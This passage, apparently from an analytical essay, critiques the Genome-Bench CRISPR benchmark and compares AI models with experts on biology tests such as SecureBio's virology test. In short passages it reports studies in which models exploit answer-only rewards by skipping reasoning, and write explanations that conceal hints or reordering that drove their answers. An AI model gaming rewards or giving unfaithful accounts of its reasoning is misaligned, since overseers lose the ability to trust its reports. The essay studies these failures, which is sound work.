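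In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answer from two of every five questions on a reading test. When models were allowed to leave a question unanswered but "none" was not printed as an option, Qwen3-32B still answered 99% of the questions with no correct answer. When "none" was printed, this fell to 52%, but the model also rejected 11% of the questions that did have a correct answer, up from zero. Ten of the eleven models showed the same kind of trade-off.

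Their own fix, answer pooling, needs no new options because it combines those of several related questions into one list, from which the model has to assign an answer to each question. With five GPQA questions sharing 20 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2%, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 65.5% to 50.8%. On MMLU-Pro, with three questions sharing 30 options, Gemini lost about one point and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 18.

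The small model's larger loss on MMLU-Pro need not contradict Ovcharov's finding that the strongest models get the most from the options, because the two experiments measure different kinds of help. Eltahir and colleagues had their models answer with little or no written reasoning. Pooling mostly takes away the chance to eliminate a few poor options, and that chance matters most to a model that doesn't know the answer. Ovcharov's models saw the options without the question, so their success depended on how much they could infer from the wording.

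Pooling would suit the many Genome-Bench items about cloning guides into the same few plasmids, but good advice for one failed cloning often applies to another, so someone would have to check each pool for extra correct answers. The two-step method used with BixBench would need less preparation. The tested model would answer the question freely, and a second model would pick the matching option or report that there was none. A specialist could then review the unmatched answers, which would include both mistakes and better advice than the answer key gives.

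## Whether a right answer shows sound reasoning

Even without answer options to give clues, a right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. A specialist might work from the symptoms of a failed experiment to its cause. A model can reach the same answer by recalling the original thread or another page with the same advice, or by applying habits learned from similar items, such as preferring the option that sounds most like a practical tip. It can also guess and then write an explanation to fit the guess. People do all of these things too, and much of what looks like reasoning in an experienced scientist is memory. But a claim about expert reasoning requires some way to tell which of these happened, and Genome-Bench's score depends only on the letter the model chose.

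### What the training rewards

Yin and colleagues used Genome-Bench's training items for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For each question, the model wrote four responses, each an explanation followed by a letter. A response earned 2 points if the letter matched the key and 1 point if it followed the required format. The quality of the explanation did not affect the score, so a nonsensical explanation in the required format scored as high as a careful one with the same letter.

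The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, judges each response against the other three. If a response earns *r*, and the four rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, its advantage is

*A* = (*r* − *m*)/*σ*.

Suppose all four responses follow the format and one has the right letter. The rewards are 3, 1, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The right response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while the others each get about −0.6 and become less likely. The advantage applies to every word of a response, so when a model gives the right letter after a bad explanation, training reinforces both.

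How much harm this does depends on how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the optimistic view that rewarding right answers also encourages correct reasoning. The case for this view is that sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, so it earns more reward and becomes more common, even though nobody checks it.

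Multiple choice weakens this effect. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the chance that a model picks the key despite unsound reasoning as

(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of options, *λ* is the weight of random guessing, and *s* is the model's tendency to favor the key for other reasons. With five options, a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. Weak distractors raise *s*, which can be much higher than that.

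Suppose half of a model's explanations are sound and lead to the keyed answer 95% of the time. If the unsound half lead to it 60% of the time because the distractors are poor, 39% of the rewarded responses contain unsound reasoning. If they lead to it only 5% of the time, as they might on a free-response question, the share falls to 5%.

Guo and colleagues found that distractors affect what a model learns. They trained Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Pro questions cut down to two options and tested it on questions with ten. It scored 39.9% after training with the weakest distractor for each question and 47.0% with the strongest. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports the same problem. Complex medical questions often had answers that were easy to guess.

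### An 18-point gain

Yin and colleagues trained five open models in this way and ran them on the 661 test items:

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.85% | 76.85% | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.41% | 65.66% | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.64% | 72.92% | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.98% | 71.10% | 15.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 62.18% | 74.28% | 12.1 |

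Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but it scored about as well as the leading commercial models of early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 77.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.4%. With 661 items, each score is uncertain by about three points either way. Unlike Qwen, however, the commercial models had not been trained on thousands of items from the same source.

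The gain may mean that the models became better at reasoning about gene editing, or that they adapted to this source by learning what forum experts tend to recommend and how GPT-4o writes distractors.

The reinforcement learning results rule out simple memorization of the training items. When Yin and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the stored explanations and answer letters, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 68.8% on the training items but only 50.2% on the test items, barely above its starting point. Reinforcement learning produced no such gap. However, the test items come from the same forum and pipeline, so habits specific to that source would carry over to them just as well as knowledge of biology would.

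Repeated attempts provide a second piece of evidence for better reasoning. Yin and colleagues gave the models up to 16 tries at each question and counted the question as solved if any try was right. The trained Qwen2.5-7B stayed clearly ahead of the untrained version as the number of tries grew, which they take as a sign of new knowledge or new patterns of reasoning. The gap narrowed for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so its training may only have made existing abilities more reliable.

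Getting the right answer at least once in sixteen attempts is weak evidence of sound reasoning when a question has five options, because random guessing would do so 97% of the time. A model that still misses the answer must be repeatedly choosing other options. It could improve by learning the biology, or by learning which kind of option tends to be correct. Repeated attempts can also mislead when there are no options. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a small model trained on answer-only rewards solved far fewer problems from a mathematics contest when its reasoning also had to be right.

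A transfer test would separate the two readings better. Researchers could give the trained and untrained models three new sets of questions:

- gene-editing questions that specialists wrote for another benchmark;
- Genome-Bench's own test questions without their options;
- questions from forum threads posted after the archive ended.

Researchers could also train another copy of the model on items that the same pipeline had made from an unrelated forum. If the original training improved reasoning about CRISPR, most of the gain should remain on the new CRISPR questions, and the copy should improve little on Genome-Bench. If the models adapted to the format, most of the gain should disappear on the new questions, and the copy should improve substantially on Genome-Bench. Yin and colleagues appear to have tested the trained models only on Genome-Bench.

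*Med-RLVR* (2025) provides some evidence that rewarding only the answer can teach a model something that transfers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on medical multiple-choice questions matched supervised fine-tuning on similar questions and beat it by 8 points on questions from outside the training distribution. But the study used only multiple-choice questions, and the model also learned to exploit the reward by skipping the reasoning and answering directly.

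Models clearly learn some things about the format from such training. Guo and colleagues trained models on questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options and tested each model on all five versions. The models did best when the test had as many options as the training questions, and got worse as the numbers diverged. Every Genome-Bench question has five options, so its scores can't show whether a model's performance depends on that number. Fodor draws a parallel with human testing, where coaching raises people's scores on parts of an IQ test, but the coached scores predict their performance on other tasks less well.

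### Explanations that don't fit the answer

The explanations that Qwen2.5-7B gave for the ten sample items, before and after training, provide a more direct view.

Item 63 is the question about changing the PAM on a repair template. Before training, the model chose "no" and explained that the change was not usually necessary or beneficial. After training, it chose the answer marked correct but still misunderstood the change. Its explanation was against changing the PAM because this could interfere with Cas9's ability to cut the site, but preventing that cut is the purpose of the change.

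Item 140 concerns the GeCKO library, a large collection of guide RNAs for knocking out genes. To find out which guides are present in a sample, researchers copy the guide sequences with short pieces of DNA called primers, then read the copies on an Illumina sequencing machine. According to the key, one primer should have a "stagger", a few extra bases that vary from copy to copy so that the machine doesn't read the same base everywhere at once. The other should carry a barcode that identifies the sample. The trained model chose this option but justified it with the argument for option d, a distractor, which is that the copies would be under 800 base pairs long, the best length for the machine.

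In item 7, the questioner asks how to handle library guides that match several genes. The correct answer is to make a list of unique guides while keeping track of those with more than one target. After training, the model chose this answer and explained that it was crucial to "manage them properly", but didn't say how. The same explanation would fit three of the four distractors: removing the duplicates, keeping one of each set, or analysing them separately.

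In at least one of the ten examples, the trained model gave a good reason for its answer. In item 23, an analysis tool rejects identifiers such as NM_004036.3, and the keyed answer is to type the gene's name instead. The untrained model suggested contacting the support team. The trained model identified these as mRNA identifiers and inferred that the tool might need gene names, a more useful answer. So training may have taught the model some real domain knowledge as well as habits, but we can't estimate how much of each from ten selected examples.

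Yin and colleagues could have measured them. They had an expert sort explanations from their best system, a router that sends each question to one of four trained models, into three grades:

- **Correct reasoning.** Asked about a control for getting DNA into cells, the system recommended adding a vector that makes the cells glow green, and justified this by standard laboratory practice.
- **Partially wrong reasoning.** The system correctly blamed "off-target effects" for the result of a screen but misdescribed the mechanism.
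- **Completely wrong reasoning.** The system chose the option that a self-targeting guide makes a certain kind of DNA repair less frequent, then claimed that the repair would be blocked completely.

They published examples of each grade but no counts, so a reader can't tell whether unsound explanations accompany one right answer in twenty or one in two. The explanations came from the 35 questions on which they also compared models with human experts. Each system answered every question three times, so there were only 105 explanations per system to count. They conclude that right answers can come with reasoning far from an expert's, and that training should supervise the reasoning directly.

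The three grades also leave out sound reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, such as the untrained model's argument for hygromycin in item 109. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a medical benchmark that can detect both kinds of mismatch, because it grades a model's reasoning against detailed rationales written by experts. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong answer after partly correct reasoning, and in another, flawed reasoning led to a right answer. Genome-Bench stores an expert's explanation with each answer, so similar grading is possible in principle, but some of the explanations would be little help. For example, the one for the question about T-DNA in plants only restates the answer.

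### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Even when a model gives a sound explanation, it may not have used that reasoning to choose its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes experiments in which researchers reordered the answer options or included the answer in the prompt as a hint. The models often changed their answers to match, then wrote plausible derivations that didn't mention the reordering or the hint.

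More recent work suggests that this depends on how much a model needs to reason. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from partway through their reasoning. They first used a small classifier, called a probe, to read the model's internal activity. They also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. Finally, they had a separate model read the text so far and judge whether the first model had reached an answer.

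On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the separate reader could not find the answer until much later. The model's answer was in effect already fixed while its written reasoning still treated the choice as open. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the probe and the reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of that model's reasoning on GPQA Diamond was probably for show as well.

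*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other research that similarly found written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Many Genome-Bench items need only one fact, such as whether Cas9 can cut a template that still has its PAM, so explanations on those items are likely to be the least informative about how the model chose its answer.

The closest parallel to Genome-Bench's training is in Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained models from the same Qwen2.5 family with rewards based on the final answer, on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, and measured two properties of the reasoning:

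- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off at successive points, checked how likely the model was to give its final answer from there, and averaged the difference from the full reasoning. A value near zero means the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.
- **Sufficiency.** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. If its two answers agreed, the reasoning was sufficient.

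Training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the tasks that ended with low values for both, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well as one trained to reason first. Evidently the models had learned to do those tasks without using the reasoning they wrote.

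These results come from puzzles rather than biology questions, so they don't prove that the same happened on Genome-Bench, but the same checks would be easy to run there. If Qwen2.5-7B reached about 77% after being trained to answer with only a letter, the explanations would not be responsible for its gain. A sufficiency check should also catch items like 140, where a reader who saw only the explanation and the options would probably choose d.

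Yu and colleagues found two remedies. In one, the model first learned from a stronger model's worked reasoning, and as few as 64 examples helped considerably. In the other, they added a reward for causal importance or sufficiency, which improved both properties and kept accuracy about the same. Neither guarantees correct reasoning, since a model can depend on a false argument and state it clearly.

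### What the model may have seen before

Contamination can come from training on the public forum threads and, for newer models, on the finished items and their keys, which have been available for download since 2025. GPT-4o's rewriting disguises the questions but doesn't change the advice, and some keys keep the expert's own words.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates memorization, meaning near-exact reproduction of earlier text, from reasoning. Its example is an MMLU question about the name of a logical fallacy, which a person could not work out without having met the term. Item 58 in Genome-Bench is a clearer case of a question that requires recall, because nobody can deduce the web address of a plasmid sequence. Recall and reasoning are harder to separate in troubleshooting questions. A specialist who remembers that an old protocol left out DTT is using expertise, and a model that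 remembered it would also be useful to a laboratory. Recall of the original discussion thread becomes a problem when someone takes the score as evidence that the model could diagnose a failure nobody has posted about.

An older result shows how far scores can fall on new questions. SciEval, a science benchmark of about 18,000 questions, includes some that are generated by a program. Fodor reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of SciEval's fixed physics questions but only 26% of the newly generated ones. He attributes the difference to contamination, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty. Changing the numbers in a question doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a model can still learn the question's form. Fodor cites an estimate that this kind of familiarity raised the scores of GPT-3-generation models by about 20 points.

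In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for familiarity by changing the options instead of the questions. They replaced the right option in 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer to 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions. DeepSeek-R1's score fell the least, from 63 right answers to 57 (8.8 percentage points), and Llama 3.3 70B's fell the most, from 55 to 29 (38.2 points).

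Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score. That standard is too strict, because "none" was the correct answer to every altered question. The study therefore can't distinguish poor reasoning from a general reluctance to choose "none", which other experiments have found in models that had already worked through a question. The study also had no human comparison, and doctors might also have settled for the best remaining treatment. But a general reluctance doesn't explain why some models' scores fell much more than others'. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, which suggests that they depended less on recognizing a familiar answer.

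Guo and colleagues chose Qwen2 over the newer Qwen2.5 for their experiments because they were concerned about contamination. Genome-Bench's best single trained model is a Qwen2.5 model. Earlier exposure to the forum can't by itself explain an 18-point gain, since the model had the same exposure before it was trained on the benchmark. But that training might have made it better at retrieving forum content from its earlier training data.

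Threads with items in both the training set and the test set could explain some of the gain. If Yin and colleagues chose the 20% test set at random, then for a test item from a two-item thread, the chance that the other item was in the training set was about 80%. For a test item from a three-item thread, the chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set was about 96%.

Such pairs can share an answer, as the two questions about cell sorting do. Suppose a quarter of the test items were closely related to items in the training set, and training raised accuracy on those from 59% to 95%. That would add 9 points to the overall score, half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain. The true figure may be much smaller, and the benchmark's makers could check by matching items to threads. An even stricter split would use threads up to 2019 for training and later ones for testing, which would also show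 whether the models can handle techniques that don't appear in the earlier threads.

### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Even if a model has not seen the answer, it may succeed mostly by knowing the right facts. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowledge from reasoning. They combined 15,567 questions from ten benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and LAB-Bench, into a collection called SciReas. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on it with a low and a high limit on reasoning, and kept the 1,260 questions that at least one of the models got wrong with the low limit and right with the high one. A model has the same stored knowledge in both settings, so these questions, called SciReas-Pro, should depend more on reasoning.

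Human reviewers attributed 90% of a sample of the low-effort mistakes to insufficient reasoning, not missing knowledge. GPT-5 scored 3 points higher with high effort than with low effort on SciReas, the full collection, and 12 points higher on SciReas-Pro, the new set. A large increase in reasoning therefore made only a small difference to its score on SciReas, even though Li and colleagues had picked the source tasks for needing several steps of reasoning.

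In their second experiment, Li and colleagues kept the reasoning ability fixed and changed the knowledge. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question, extracted general facts from its reasoning, and gave these to weaker models along with the question. One of the weaker models was Qwen2.5-7B, the base model that Yin and colleagues trained. For comparison, they also trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on long worked solutions in mathematics, science or both.

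| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | LAB-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Original, with facts from DeepSeek-R1 | 47.2% | 41.4% |
| Trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 30.2% |
| Trained on science | 41.6% | 31.8% |
| Trained on both | 40.8% | 33.8% |

On LAB-Bench, the set closest to practical biology, training in reasoning made almost no difference, while the facts added 9 points. This makes it less likely that Qwen2.5-7B gained 18 points on Genome-Bench mainly by reasoning better. The comparison is loose, because Li and colleagues used supervised training on other material. Learning new facts about CRISPR would be a real improvement, but in knowledge rather than reasoning.

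The experiment doesn't separate the two abilities completely. DeepSeek-R1's facts came from an attempt at the same question, so supplying them also gave the weaker model information about what was relevant, and judging relevance is part of expert reasoning. Li and colleagues found evidence of this overlap. Facts extracted from the mathematics-trained model's reasoning helped the original Qwen more than facts from its own, raising its MMLU-Pro score from 59.0% to 63.7%. Yet both models did about equally well when tested on those facts directly. The original model could already recall most of them when asked, but had not produced them when they were relevant.

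Yin and colleagues' published scores are weak and mixed evidence of how much reasoning helps on Genome-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write long reasoning. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 71.4%, while GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, scored 73.8%. These models differ in other ways, so a fairer test would run one model on the 661 items at low and high reasoning effort, as Li and colleagues did. The items it answers correctly only at high effort would be the best candidates for a smaller test of reasoning, once a specialist had checked their answer keys.

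## What comparisons with human experts show

A Genome-Bench score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, which is the score human specialists get on the same items under stated conditions. DeepSeek-R1's 79% would look weak if specialists scored 95%, but if they scored 60%, either the model would be remarkable or the items would be flawed.

Yin and colleagues gave three specialists in CRISPR and molecular biology the same 35 questions, all labelled Medium or Hard. The specialists had 60 minutes, could not use outside sources, and had to write an explanation before choosing an option. Three AI systems each answered the same questions three times.

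| Who answered | The 35 questions | All 661 test items |
|---|---|---|
| Three specialists (average) | 73.3% | Not tested |
| Router with four trained models | 67.6% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7% | 79.0% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-7B | 61.9% | 76.9% |

The router's 81.1% is not comparable with the specialists' 73.3%, because the specialists never took the full test. All three systems scored 13 to 15 points lower on the 35 questions than on the full test, and the specialists might also have scored higher on a set that included Easy items.

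Yin and colleagues do not make clear how they chose the 35 questions. In the main text they describe the questions as a "curated" set of challenging, diverse and realistic problems, but in an appendix they describe them as "randomly selected". Scores on these questions can be used to estimate scores on all the Medium and Hard items only if the sample was random. If the set was curated, the curators may have avoided items with doubtful answer keys, which would raise everyone's score.

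### A gap of two questions

Each percentage is based on 105 answers, from three sets of answers to 35 questions. The specialists answered 77 correctly and the router 71, so the 5.7-point gap is six answers, or the equivalent of two questions.

The standard error of a score *p* on *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For *p* = 0.733 and *n* = 35, the standard error is 7.5 points, so the specialists' accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Having three specialists improves the estimate somewhat. If their answers to the same question were unrelated, the sample would in effect be 105 separate answers, with a standard error of 4.3 points. The true standard error is probably between the two, because some questions are harder for everybody. Neither figure allows for the chance that three other specialists would have scored higher or lower.

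Even with 105 independent answers on each side, the gap would have a standard error of 6.3 points, which is larger than the gap itself. Comparing the specialists and the router question by question might give a more precise result. The published averages are consistent with Yin and colleagues' conclusion that trained models are rapidly approaching expert accuracy, but also with the router having already matched the experts or still being well behind them.

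On the full 661-item test, a score of 73.3% would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and the gap between two such scores would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a 5.7-point gap would be fairly clear.

The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is the fairest of the three, because the other two systems were trained on items from the same forum and the specialists apparently had no such practice. All three systems date from early 2025, so the results don't show how the best current models would do.

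### What 73.3% can mean

Yin and colleagues treat the specialists' score as a baseline for expert reasoning and also call it a "strong performance upper bound", although a model could score higher. The score is surprisingly low for questions whose answer keys came from other specialists. The questions may have been hard, had more than one defensible option, or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The specialists may also have been working outside their own areas, since Genome-Bench's sample items cover fruit flies, mouse embryos and sequencing, and few people work on all of these.

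The three specialists' individual answers would help to separate these explanations:

| Pattern in the answers | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three choose the same option, and it isn't the key | Wrong key |
| They split between two options and give good reasons for both | Ambiguous item |
| Their wrong answers scatter, with hesitant explanations | Hard item |
| Only the one who works on the topic is right | Others outside their specialty |
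| Mistakes pile up in the last few questions | Too little time |

The simplest check is to count the questions that all three got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, this would happen on about 2% of the questions, or fewer than one question in 35. If they all missed the same questions, the count would be about nine. A high count would suggest that the mistakes came from problems with the questions or answer keys, while a count near zero would suggest that they came from gaps in what each person knew.

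Yin and colleagues already have the answers and the written explanations, so this analysis would need no new test. They report the average but not how often the specialists agreed. They could also show the specialists the answer keys afterwards and ask which ones they would accept.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

A larger comparison comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. Like Genome-Bench, it draws on problems that scientists met in their own work, but the scientists wrote the questions specifically for the test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the nonprofit recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was almost six years), many of them at a virology conference. Sixty-eight of them together wrote more than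 500 questions about what went wrong or what to do next in a given experimental situation.

Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers were anonymous to each other. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Genome-Bench lacks these checks and has no images, although laboratory scientists often have to judge a problem by looking at cells or a gel.

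The usual format is multi-select, with credit only for choosing exactly the correct statements. This makes scores look low. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If those judgments are independent, they will get all five right only 22% of the time. Someone who judges 85% of statements correctly will get all five right 44% of the time. Blind guessing would succeed about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on Genome-Bench. Someone who scores 22% on this test therefore doesn't necessarily know less than someone who scores 73% on Genome-Bench.

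SecureBio also matched questions to people more carefully. Each expert in the baseline answered questions from the areas they considered their strongest. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), they had not written or reviewed any of those questions. They could use the internet, as Epoch AI notes, but still averaged only 22.1%. To rank a model, SecureBio compared its score with each expert's on the questions that expert had answered.

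| Model | Score on the full test | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |

The first three results are from the test's release in April 2025. The earliest model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found it was the second model to beat every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last score is from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. For the newest model, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes across its biology benchmarks, with no distinct jump.

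Matching questions to specialties largely rules out the possibility that the experts scored low because they were answering questions outside their field. The gap is also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for the strongest models. But a rank of 100% is less precise than it sounds, because some experts answered few questions. On another SecureBio test, World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 also ranked at 100%, although one expert who had answered only two questions did at least as well.

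SecureBio points out that each answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and interprets the results to mean that models identify this consensus better than individual experts do. This is plausible, since the models have read papers, forums and patents from the whole field, while a virologist knows a few techniques very well. Identifying the consensus is a useful ability, but scoring against it means that an expert with a sound minority view loses points. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and acknowledged that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard for judging models. Some of the 46% of questions that GPT-5.6 Sol missed may be such cases.

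### Individual experts and expert consensus

OpenAI uses a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology to judge whether its models could help someone cause harm. It created the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents, and has never published them, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field to answer the tacit-knowledge questions, and only people who have tried the procedure themselves are supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions.

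The test has several human reference scores. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and the experts' consensus scored 80%. In its earlier documentation for the model o1, OpenAI gave a median of 57% for what seems to be the same test. In August 2025, all the models in the comparison scored above 63% but no higher than 80%. A reader could therefore judge a model that scored 70% to be better than most experts or worse than experts, depending on which reference score they saw.

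By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 81.67%, just above the consensus, while OpenAI reported that the standard GPT-5.5 was still below it. OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of questions, but 49 right answers out of 60 would give 81.67%. If the test is that short, GPT-5.5 Pro beat the consensus by one question. The result still counts against the idea that models can't acquire knowledge that scientists seldom write down. Either enough of that knowledge has been written down somewhere, or models can infer it from other writing.

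A consensus usually beats its members because different people know different things and tend to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones. The same would probably be true on Genome-Bench. If the three specialists made independent mistakes, at least two of them would be right on 82% of the questions, so a simple vote would score at least 82%, well above the router's 67.6%. The vote would gain less if their mistakes overlapped. A group score is arguably the better comparison for a benchmark made from a forum, because scientists went there for knowledge they lacked.

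### The conditions of a fair baseline

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a general framework for comparing AI systems with people. It recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. This is sensible for comparing abilities, but the same conditions can affect people and models very differently.

Yin and colleagues' specialists had 60 minutes, or about 100 seconds per question, including the time to write an explanation. A model can write hundreds of words of reasoning in 100 seconds. Experts on the forum had no time limit, and the first reply to DHC took six days. The 60-minute limit probably lowered the specialists' scores, but how much depends on whether they missed questions for lack of time or lack of knowledge.

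A ban on sources also puts a person at a greater disadvantage than a model, which has absorbed much of the literature in training. A scientist who forgets which resistance gene a plasmid carries would normally look at its map. Search isn't always much help. Virologists who could use it scored 22.1%, but their test excluded questions that a search could easily answer. On Genome-Bench, a search might turn up the original thread, so a baseline with internet access would need to block the forum's archive, much as OpenAI blocks certain websites when it lets models browse during its virology test. A specialist would also use software, not memory, to find out whether a guide RNA matches several genes.

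Two baselines would therefore be useful. Testing specialists under the same restrictions as the model would show how the two compare on the test. Testing specialists with their usual sources, software and colleagues, and perhaps a day to answer, would show how well a laboratory could already answer the questions without the model. A third group, specialists with access to the model, would show whether it adds anything to their own judgment.

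Readers need to know how any comparison with experts was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their scores, the testing conditions, and any differences from the test the model took. Yin and colleagues report several of these details but say little about the specialists' qualifications or recruitment. In its description of its tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI doesn't state how many experts took it.

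In August 2025, OpenAI compared models on SecureBio's virology questions with an "average human baseline" of 40%. In April 2026, it described the set in the same words, as 350 unpublished questions, but gave a median expert baseline of 22.1%. The change may reflect different experts, a different version of the questions or a different scoring rule. A model that scored 35% would be below the first baseline but far above the second.

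### Beating experts on a test and replacing them at work

Test questions come with the problem already framed, but framing the problem is part of an expert's work. SecureBio partly accepts the objection that asking such detailed questions already takes expertise. It replies that with manuals, tutorials and the models themselves, a less experienced person can reach the point where they get stuck, which is where the test begins. That seems right for many standard techniques, but test scores can't confirm it because it is a claim about people using models. Trials with novices in the lab address it more directly.

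Experts also have options at work that a test doesn't offer. A virologist who doesn't recognize a problem can ask a colleague who does, or run a simple control experiment before giving an opinion. On a test, both count as failing to answer. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls routinely consulting several colleagues during a PhD, showing them images and notebook pages. A model that outscores each of those colleagues could be the best one to ask first, even if it couldn't do any of their jobs.

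SecureBio's experts saw this difference when they worked with GPT-5.6 Sol at length. The model had outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, and SecureBio found that it gave experts meaningful help with technical tasks. But the experts still had to contribute to the work because the model's judgment and perspective were limited.

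## Scores on research tasks that offer no answer options

LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, tests practical biology mostly with multiple-choice questions. They cover finding facts in papers, reading figures, using databases, handling DNA sequences and troubleshooting protocols. Its makers offered answer options, pasted DNA sequences into the prompt, and showed figures without the papers they came from, to make grading easy and suit the models of the time. Models have since come close to the maximum score on some parts.

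*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) removed most of these simplifications. Most of its 1,912 tasks require a written answer, and many require the model to find the right paper, patent or database entry first. When a model designs primers, a program simulates the reaction to check whether they would work. On the kinds of task that both tests cover, each model's accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new one.

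The lack of answer options can't explain all of that drop, because much else about the tasks changed too. Specialists wrote new questions about figures and tables, as well as most of the questions about papers. The database questions concern more obscure entries, and the protocols are longer.

The figure and table questions isolate the effect of searching. Each comes in three versions, in which the model sees the figure or table, gets the whole paper, or has to find the paper itself. All three require a written answer, and accuracy fell from each version to the next. A similar comparison could isolate the effect of answer options, since some of the literature questions are LAB-Bench questions reworded to work without options. Laurent and colleagues do not seem to report separate scores for those questions.

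### ProtocolQA with and without options

ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, allows a closer comparison. Each question contains a common published protocol with a serious error planted in it, describes the laboratory result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI converted 108 of the multiple-choice questions to short-answer format, a version that its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes as harder and more realistic. Since the protocols and errors are the same, any difference in a model's score between the two versions would come mostly from the answer options and the grading.

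Nobody appears to have published scores for the same model on both the multiple-choice and short-answer versions of *ProtocolQA*. The LLM Stats leaderboard lists only one model on the multiple-choice version, Grok 4.1 Thinking, at 79.0%. OpenAI uses the short-answer version for its own models. Running a few models on both versions of 108 questions would cost little and would give a better estimate of how much answer options raise scores in practical biology than all of LABBench2 does.

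Removing the options also makes answers harder to grade fairly, because a model tends to suggest several possible fixes, one of which may be right. For ProtocolQA2, the version in LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues added an instruction to name only one important error. That makes grading fairer, but a scientist with a failed experiment might well prefer a short list of possible causes.

### Protocols that experts had used themselves

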